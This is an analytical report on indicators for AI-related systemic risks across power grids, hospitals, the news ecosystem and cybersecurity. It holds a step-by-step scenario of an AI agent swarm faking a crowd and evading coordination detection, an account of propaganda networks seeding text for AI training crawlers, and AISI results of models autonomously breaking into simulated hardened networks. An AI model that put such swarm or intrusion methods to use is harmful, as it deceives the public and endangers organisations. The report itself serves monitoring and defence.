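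Planners struggle to forecast demand from the queue of requests to connect to the grid. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests for more than 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90% of it for data centres, while the state's record demand was 91 GW, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). In February, only 5.7 GW of the load that had gone through ERCOT's process for large users was operating, according to figures in a conference presentation published by NERC (2026). Developers often apply in several places and build in one, so most of the projects in the queue will probably never be built.

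A planner can weight each group of projects by the share likely to be built:

expected load = Σ (share built × requested load)

In September, ERCOT provisionally placed projects totalling 66.4 GW in a top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier, and excluded another 302.2 GW from the study. If developers build 60%, 20% and 2% of these respectively, the expected load is about 71 GW. If they build 40%, 10% and 1%, it is about 42 GW. These percentages are invented. The 29 GW difference is almost a third of the record demand, and nobody has enough history with AI data centres to choose confidently between the two sets of assumptions.

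National forecasts have moved just as sharply. NERC's latest long-term assessment projects that American summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW in ten years, almost 70% more than the previous forecast, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*. A revision that large is a reason to treat the forecast with caution. If it is too low, the grid may run short of power, and if it is too high, other customers may pay for lines and power stations that nobody needs. The pause in Texas adds to the uncertainty because it could affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast, according to Walton (2026) in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

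The Texas audit of data centers may improve forecasts of power demand without reducing the danger that sites suddenly disconnect from the grid. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) lists what developers must disclose, including ownership, tax breaks, water use and expected power demand, but the list does not include how a site's backup systems respond to a voltage dip.

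### Indicators for data-centre load

The most important indicator is how much load a single fault can remove. Suppose that three data centres draw power from the same area.

| Data centre | Load | After one dip | After three dips in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (batteries, counts dips) | 500 MW | Returns within seconds | Stays off |
| B (flywheel and diesel) | 300 MW | Stays off | Stays off |
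| C (batteries, no counting) | 200 MW | Returns within seconds | Returns within seconds |
| Lasting loss | | 300 MW (30%) | 800 MW (80%) |

The total load is the same in both cases, so a map of large loads alone would miss the difference. The grid company could also reduce the lasting loss by making its line retry less often, without any change at the data centres. To judge the danger, it can calculate

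exposure = largest loss from one credible fault / largest sudden loss the grid can absorb

If this grid can absorb a loss of 1,000 MW, exposure is 0.8. One more 300 MW data centre with the same settings as A would raise it to 1.1, and a single failed lightning arrester could then cause a serious disturbance. The grid company should repeat the calculation at the higher voltage that follows the first loss, to check for a second wave of losses like the one in Virginia. It should also compare the result with recordings of real faults, because a site's settings may differ from what its owner reported.

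| Indicator | Where the data could come from | Is it regularly available? |
|---|---|---|
| Large load by substation and surrounding area | Connection agreements, PJM's new registry | Utilities have it, but no regular public series exists |
| Ride-through settings of each site | Questions in NERC's alert, later its standards | Not yet |
| Share of an area's load that one fault can disconnect | Fault studies, checked against recordings | No, only reports after large events |
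| Forecast error | Past forecasts compared with metered demand | Yes, but the history for AI data centres is short |

The registry covers users of 50 MW or more and will record each user's location and schedule for increasing demand. FERC approved it on 9 October 2026, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. Adding backup settings to the registry would probably be the easiest way to fill the second row of the table for PJM's area.

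### AI in the control of infrastructure

Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes. AI plays several roles in it, which differ in how directly a mistake can affect the machinery.

| Use | What the AI does | How an error does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts demand, wind and sunshine | Too few power stations are ready |
| Dispatch | Helps decide which power stations run | Lines overload or reserves run low |
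| Maintenance | Predicts which equipment will fail | A transformer fails without warning |
| Industrial control | Adjusts valves, pumps or cooling | The process leaves its safe range |

Forecasting is probably the most established of these uses on power grids. Britain's grid operator, for example, uses machine learning to forecast solar output. The software that schedules power stations is mostly conventional optimisation, but it relies on forecasts, so an error in an AI forecast can change which stations run even if AI doesn't schedule them directly. If several neighbouring grids use the same AI weather model and it fails to predict a calm evening, they may all run short of wind power at once and have little electricity to sell each other.

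AI has directly controlled physical equipment in a few well-known cases. Google reported in 2018 that it had let an AI system adjust the cooling of its data centres, within limits and with staff able to take over. In 2022, the engineering company Yokogawa reported that AI had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Both accounts come from companies with a reason to advertise success, and they show only that such control is possible. Nobody publishes a regular count of the plants or control rooms that use it.

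Official guidance is sound but does not fill the gap, because it does not show how many operators follow it. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to establish whether AI is the right tool, test it before use, keep people responsible for decisions and have a safe way of running without it. It also says vendors should disclose AI in their products, and warns against letting large language models make safety decisions. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time grid operations likewise treats AI as an aid to human operators.

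### Loss of manual skill

The CISA guidance also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. This is a vulnerability because manual operation is a backup for automated systems. After a cyber-attack cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, crews restored it within hours by going to substations and operating switches by hand. If an operator automates such work and stops practising it, this backup weakens even though the system appears to run better than before.

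Direct evidence that AI erodes operators' skills is lacking for power grids, but there is some from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

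Research on pilots suggests which skills fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. An infrastructure drill should therefore make staff diagnose a problem themselves, not just follow a checklist for opening a valve.

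Time is the other constraint. Manual operation protects a service only if

time to notice + time to take over + time to restore < time the buffer lasts

Drills at one site at a time cannot reveal a shortage of people trained to restart equipment by hand when several sites fail together. Suppose a water company has four pumping stations, each with a tank that lasts seven hours. It takes an hour to notice a failure, two hours for a crew to arrive and an hour to restart the pumps by hand. Each station would pass a drill, because the total is four hours. But if all four use the same AI controller and it fails everywhere at once, a single crew that needs two more hours for each further station will finish after four, six, eight and ten hours, so the last two stations will run dry.

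### Indicators for control uses

| Indicator | How to measure it | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions carried out without human approval | Logs of AI outputs and of the actions that followed | Counts trivial and dangerous decisions alike |
| Manual-operation drills passed | Unannounced drills on every shift | Few drills, so weak statistics |
| Time to return to manual control | The same drills, timed from the failure to stable operation | Usually covers one site at a time |
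| Operators that share a vendor or model | Contracts and vendors' own disclosures | Misses AI embedded in other products |

No authority regularly publishes any of these figures for the power sector. Operators would have to produce most of them from their own logs.

The first indicator should count every AI output that changes a physical process without a person checking it, and weight each by the power or water involved. Otherwise, a control room that requires approval for every AI recommendation but feeds an AI forecast straight into its dispatch software could report that AI decides nothing. Approval can also be a formality, as with human review at banks, so the log should record how often operators reject a recommendation and how long they spend on each one.

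Pass rates based on only a few drills can be misleading. An operator that has passed all ten of its drills could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Pooling drills from many similar operators would give a more reliable figure, provided they all use the same test.

NERC's standards already require the main grid operators to test once a year how long they take to move to a backup control centre, with a limit of two hours. But if the backup centre runs the same AI tools as the main one, the test doesn't show how the operator would cope if those tools failed. The operator could switch the tools off for part of the annual test and record how well its staff manage without them.

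The time taken to notice a failure is worth logging separately, because an AI system may still look normal when it is wrong. Before the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, a bug in conventional software silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and the operators did not realise it for more than an hour.

### Hospitals

Health care has better data on AI use than other physical services. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey of 2,425 hospitals. It found that 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. About half of all the hospitals therefore relied on one company for both records and predictive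 models, and could lose both in the same outage.

A shared model can also keep running while giving wrong results in many hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model was made by Epic, a large American health records vendor, and hundreds of hospitals used it at the time. It missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the findings and later revised the model.

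Hospitals could have found such errors by comparing the model's alerts with their own patients' outcomes. In the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. An authority could create a direct indicator by collecting the results of the accuracy checks, grouped by model and version. If 50 hospitals reported that the same version missed most cases, the shared flaw would be obvious, whereas a single hospital might blame its own data.

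There is no comparable national data series on how well hospitals work without their AI models. Many hospitals practice working on paper in case their electronic records fail. They could use the same drills to measure how long nurses take to notice that a patient is deteriorating when no alert appears, and whether newly trained staff, who may never have worked without alerts, take longer than their colleagues.

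## Indicators for the information ecosystem

The information ecosystem consists of the people, organisations and services through which a society learns what is happening, including reporters, public agencies, search engines, social media and now AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Monitoring should aim to protect the ability of people and institutions to obtain accurate information and to tell whether what appear to be many voices actually come from many different sources.

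Suppose a chemical spills into the river above a town. Residents need to be able to find out whether the tap water is safe. If a hundred online accounts then report illness from the water, the health authority also needs to be able to tell whether a hundred people wrote the posts or one person produced them all with software. Neither ability has a unit of measurement, so a monitor has to track the conditions that weaken them.

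### Reliance on a few assistants

If most residents ask the same assistant about the water, one wrong answer can mislead all of them. The best measure of this reliance is the *Digital News Report 2026* from the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford. YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the report. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. The figure was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% named AI as their main source of news.

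Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports a much higher figure in *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), where 21% of British adults had used an AI tool for news in the past month. A question about the past week would miss some occasional users whom Ofcom counted, so the two figures should not appear in one time series. Ofcom's survey also gives a rough idea of concentration, since 13% of adults had used ChatGPT, or about six in ten of those who had used any AI tool for news.

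The Reuters Institute's figure covers standalone chatbots. It leaves out people who read AI summaries at the top of search results, some of whom may not know that AI wrote them. The number of people who get some news from AI is therefore probably higher.

The 1% figure is reassuring because it means nearly everyone still has another source as a buffer against chatbot errors. But about a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. If the chatbot is wrong about the local newspaper, these users may stop trusting a source that could have corrected it. A survey could measure this buffer more directly by asking people what they did the last time they needed urgent information and whether they checked the answer elsewhere.

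### Errors in the answers

The European Broadcasting Union's (EBU) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest international tests of how assistants handle news. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and how well they separated opinion from fact, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

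| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the 45%, and without it the figure would be about 34%. The figure also doesn't measure how often users come to believe something false. An answer could fail because it linked to the wrong page, and only 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use their own reporting where possible, which is an unusual request, and their journalists were judging products that compete with the broadcasters for readers. Nobody graded ordinary news articles or search results in the same way, so there is no baseline for comparison.

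The BBC had run an earlier round, and on its own questions the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), so there seems to have been no full repeat.

Newer models do well on a narrower test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, and GPT-5 answered 85%. These results are compatible with the EBU's findings, since a chatbot can pick the right fact from five options and still write a badly sourced answer. Without the options,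 accuracy fell by 11–13% for the best systems and 16–17% for the average system.

Two weaknesses matter more for monitoring than average accuracy. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages, and chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A national average could hide that one linguistic community gets worse information. Accuracy also fell to between 19% and 70% when the question contained a false premise. A frightened resident might ask such a question, for example why the mayor shut the waterworks when nobody has shut it.

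*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closest to a regular indicator. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and plans further reports over the next year. Most answers were reliable, but some were out of date. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots dated England's last major football trophy correctly on some days and wrongly on others, which a single test would have missed.

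Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but a fixed set is good for detecting change. A monitor could add questions on emergencies and public services, and ask them in every major local language. Separate assistants often make the same mistakes, so the monitor should also count the questions that several assistants got wrong on the same day, and weight that count by each assistant's number of users.

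### Contaminated sources

False or AI-written text can reach an assistant's answers through training data or web search. If it enters the data used to train a company's next model, it may affect answers for as long as people use that model. An assistant that finds the text in a web search can repeat it within minutes. Web search matters more for current events. In tests by Suzgun and colleagues, turning it off cut accuracy by 31–46%, and most errors began when a chatbot found the wrong page or no relevant page.

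AI already writes some of the news articles that assistants search. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or fully AI-generated, usually without disclosure and most often at small local outlets. AI-written text isn't necessarily false, but it can make an error look independently confirmed. If an assistant generates a false detail about the spill, a local site prints it, and a second assistant then cites the site, residents will seem to have two sources for a detail that has no factual basis.

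Some propaganda seems to be aimed mainly at AI models. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies its articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to read and few people visit them, so they are probably meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI companies.

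That is evidence of intent, but researchers disagree about the effect. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited sites linked to the Kremlin. It suggested that chatbots cited such sites mainly when nobody else had written about the subject. The choice of questions could explain much of the gap between the two studies, because a narrow question about an invented event may lead only to the network's own pages.

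Counts of how often chatbots cite state-controlled media also need careful interpretation. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the start-up Forum AI found such citations in 35% of four chatbots' answers on foreign policy. But Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and citing Chinese state media may be appropriate in an answer about China's official position. Full Fact reported a clearer case, in which a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

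For each test question, a useful indicator would record which sites the AI assistant cited, whether any belong to a known propaganda network, and whether the answer repeated or disputed those sites' claims. It should also list separately the questions for which a search finds only sites from such networks, because a public agency can fill those gaps by publishing a reliable page.

### Fake crowds

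A malicious AI swarm, as Schroeder and colleagues define it, is a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. They adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. In the town with the spill, a swarm might work like this:

1. The operator's software maps the town's online groups and picks out those that already distrust the water company.
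2. Its agents join weeks in advance and chat about football and parking.
3. After the spill, each agent describes a different illness in the style of its group, and other agents reply with sympathy.
4. The software compares which stories get the most response and writes more like them.
5. Residents see many apparently unconnected people with the same complaint, conclude that the water is poisonous, and pass the stories on.

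Step 5 works because people reasonably treat independent reports as stronger evidence than repeated ones. The usual formula for averaging correlated opinions shows how much difference this makes. If n voices have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voices. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred voices are worth about 9.2 independent ones and a thousand are worth about 9.9. The extra 900 accounts make the crowd look ten times as large and add almost no information. If one operator controls everything the accounts say, ρ is close to 1 and the whole crowd is worth one voice.

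Platforms have traditionally looked for accounts that behave too much alike. Suppose that 10,000 links are circulating in a week and two accounts each share 20 of them. If they chose links at random, they would have 0.04 in common on average, so ten in common suggests coordination, although both accounts may simply read the same newspaper. A swarm can avoid this test by giving each agent its own links, slang and posting times, while real protesters who all share one petition may be flagged. Schroeder and colleagues accept that detection will remain an arms race, and aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, without expecting to stop them all.

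They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international institutions. It would set common standards for evidence, receive limited data in a form that protects users' privacy, and give approved researchers a secure place to analyse them. Reports from journalists, civil-society groups and whistleblowers would supplement the technical signals. An impartial body would investigate serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use as grounds for penalties.

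The common standards may be the most valuable part, because each platform now uses its own definition of a coordinated campaign and finds more of them when it searches harder. The observatory's weak point is access to data, since without a legal right to platforms' records it would depend on companies that may profit from inflated user numbers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want governments to require continuous detection and outside audits.

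No one knows how many swarms of AI agents exist. Earlier influence campaigns do not seem to have achieved much. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But people ran that campaign by hand, and AI agents would be less limited by cost and speed.

### What the persuasion experiments show

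Agents that can hold conversations may persuade better than posts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. The study, first released in June 2026, came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

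In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were poor at noticing which claims were false.

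Most of the persuasive effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

The study does not show that AI can swing an election. It did not test effects on votes or support for candidates, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences. Participants were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give an unknown account that much time. A real campaign also has persuaders on both sides. If 5% of voters had one such conversation and kept the 1.9-point shift, average opinion across the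 electorate would move by about 0.1 points on the 100-point scale. Many conversations with the same voter might do more, but nobody has tested that.

The missing indicator is therefore exposure, meaning how many people have long political conversations with AI and which company's models they use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company can decide which positions its models will argue for. If most of these conversations were with one assistant, a change to its instructions could slant them all at once, without any fake accounts.

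### The funding of original reporting

An AI assistant can summarise test results from a town's waterworks only if somebody has obtained and published them. If readers rely on the summary and never visit the newspaper that published the results, the newspaper loses the advertising and subscription revenue that pays for its next investigation. This vulnerability grows over years without an obvious failure on any one day.

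Traffic is the usual proxy. The EBU cites the *Financial Times*, which saw visits from search fall by 25–30%. AI summaries may have caused some of this fall, but changes in search rankings or readers' habits could have too. Better evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, which in 2025 analysed the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. This comparison is also imperfect, because the searches that produce summaries differ from those that do not.

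Surveys are easier to misread. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from AI to the original source, against 19% for search. But only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so roughly four in ten of those users say they click through regularly. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a figure of one in four for ChatGPT users. People also tend to overstate habits they think are good, so publishers' own records are a better source than either survey.

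Wikipedia is a good second indicator because its traffic data are public and many assistants draw on it. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. It had been counting some bots as people, and saw the decline clearly only after it improved its bot detection. Fewer visitors could eventually mean fewer volunteer editors and donors, so edits by new volunteers are worth tracking along with page views.

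Traffic is still only a proxy, because a newspaper that sells its archive to an AI company could lose readers but gain money, and a public broadcaster funded by a licence fee does not depend on traffic for its income. A direct indicator would be the number of reporters covering courts, councils and public services in each district, with a list of the districts that have none. Updating it once a year would be enough to track a slow decline.

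### Why measurement is hard

Software that tries to recognise AI-written text makes mistakes in both directions. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by such writers. Newer detectors are considerably better, but small error rates still matter when people wrote most of the text. If a detector flags a share f of all posts, catches a share s of AI posts and wrongly flags a share α of human posts, the true share of AI posts is

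p = (f − α) / (s − α)

Suppose a detector flags 9% of posts as AI-generated and catches 90% of the posts that are. The true share of AI posts is 9% if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts, but 4.7% if it wrongly flags 5%. A monitor should therefore publish the detector's error rates with the result, and measure them on local text in the local language.

Even a perfect count would measure prevalence rather than influence. A million posts that nobody reads have less influence than one that a mayor repeats on the radio. To estimate influence, researchers need to know who saw a post, how often, and what they did afterwards, and only the platforms have those records.

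Platforms have made even public posts harder to study. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and its replacement is open to fewer people.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates based on their having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. First, researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask a company directly for data that are publicly accessible on its service, such as posts and like counts. The company must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

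Second, since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for non-public data from platforms. A national regulator vets each application. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

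Researchers could use these data to answer several of the open questions, such as which users saw posts from a suspected swarm, how the platform's software recommended those posts, and what the company's own experiments showed about their effect. The Commission has also shown some willingness to enforce researchers' access rights. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches of the Act that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

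Article 40 has considerable limits. Vetting takes time, so it is better suited to studying past elections than to warning about upcoming ones. It does not cover private messages, and it covers an AI assistant only if the Commission has designated the assistant or the search engine that contains it. A monitor therefore cannot rely on it for records of what people ask assistants and what answers they get, which are the records that matter most to the first two vulnerabilities.

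### Are the fears overstated?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that AI would have modest effects on misinformation because false content was already plentiful and cheap to produce. Most people saw little of it, and those who looked for it found it easily. Better fakes would add little, since crude ones already satisfied that audience, and personalised messages had shown only small effects.

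*We looked at 78 election deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) covers elections around the world. Half of the deepfakes had no deceptive purpose, and the deceptive ones would have been easy to make without AI. This supports the view that the number of AI fakes is a poor indicator of harm.

In the persuasion experiments, a conversation with AI moved opinions more than conversations with experts did, which weakens one part of the sceptics' argument, but the effect faded quickly, which supports them. Their argument is weakest for AI assistants. Few people want falsehoods, which protects them from propaganda they would have to seek out. It does not protect someone who asks an assistant whether the tap water is safe, because that person wants the truth and is likely to act on the answer.

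## Tracking how AI changes the speed of cyber-attack and defence

A new AI model can make a bank, a hospital and a water company more vulnerable to cyber-attack on the same day, even if none of them uses AI. Suppose staff at all three log in from home through the same remote-access software. If the model makes flaws in that software easier to find, all three become easier to break into. The indicators for each sector would not change, because they measure what institutions do and what they depend on, and neither has changed. A monitor therefore needs separate indicators for how fast attackers can find and use flaws, and how fast institutions can fix them.

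### From flaw to installed patch

A software flaw usually goes through five steps.

1. Somebody finds the flaw. A researcher who finds one normally tells the software's maker in private.
2. The maker writes a patch, a change that removes the flaw.
3. The maker publishes the patch, which also tells attackers that the flaw exists.
4. Attackers develop an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to get into a system.
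5. Each institution tests the patch and installs it.

The order can change. If attackers find the flaw first, they may have an exploit before there is any patch to install.

AI speeds up finding flaws, writing patches and writing exploits. The European Systemic Risk Board (2026) warns that models now need minutes or hours to write an exploit, while experts used to need days or weeks. Installing patches is harder to speed up. The Bank of England points out that before anyone can test and install a fix, a firm has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, find the systems and services that contain it, and pass it to the right team. AI can help with much of this analysis, but installation may still have to wait until equipment can be safely restarted, such as when a hospital scanner has no patient inside it.

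An institution is exposed from the day an exploit exists until the day it installs the patch. Counting both from the day the flaw becomes public,

days exposed = days to install − days to exploit

Suppose a water company installs critical patches after 20 days and attackers need 14 days to write an exploit. The company is exposed for 6 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 19 days, even though it patches as fast as before. Even if it halved its patching time to 10 days, it would be exposed for 9.

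### How fast the models are improving

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the most useful series on what models can do in cyber-attack. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI gives models a set of self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This figure measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model may work much faster than the expert. In one AISI challenge, GPT-5.5 took about 10 minutes on a task that takes an expert about 12 hours.

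In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The newer estimate is fairly stable, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for ordinary software tasks from the results of METR, a research organisation that runs similar tests.

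Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend, so any extension of the 4.7-month trend to late 2026 is a guess. AISI's current tasks are no longer hard enough to resolve this. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI imposes the cap to keep results comparable. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

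AISI has harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step.

| Range | Network | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and undefended, with a planted 32-step route | Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

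The Mythos Preview results come from a later version of the model than the one AISI first tested. The earlier version never solved Cooling Tower, so these results also depend on which version was tested.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, contains the newest of these results. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

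Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern in tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Both solved a larger share of hard challenges than medium ones, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for the models, and an overall score would depend on the mix of challenges.

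AI developers also publish capability thresholds, which are easy to follow but coarse. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, and it assigned the rating in September. Such a threshold cannot track further improvement after a model first crosses it.

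The capability series may also have a gap. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident it reported in August 2026 and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A monitor should mark those weeks on any chart, because a flat stretch could simply reflect the pause in testing.

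### Test ranges and defended networks

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watching for intruders and no person or AI responding to alerts. Help Net Security lists other differences from a real company. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. The simulation had no cloud services or real users, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, which AISI had not intended, although the models still had no passwords.

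Other differences make the result an underestimate. The range had none of the old, forgotten equipment found in real networks, and AISI expects better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide to improve results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

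The median of 15.4 hours gives defenders a rough target. An attack of that length starting at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish by 9:30 on Saturday morning, so a company without weekend cover could lose its network before anyone looked at an alert. A company whose staff can detect an intruder and cut off the affected systems within a few hours, at any time of the week, has a fair chance of stopping it. Real networks are larger, which may slow an attacker down, but an attacker can also run many agents at once.

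Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to start some runs of the next version outside the network and others inside it. This would measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to move around afterwards. AISI also intends to add active defenders to its ranges. The most useful results would then be the share of runs that defenders detected and how far the model had got when they detected it.

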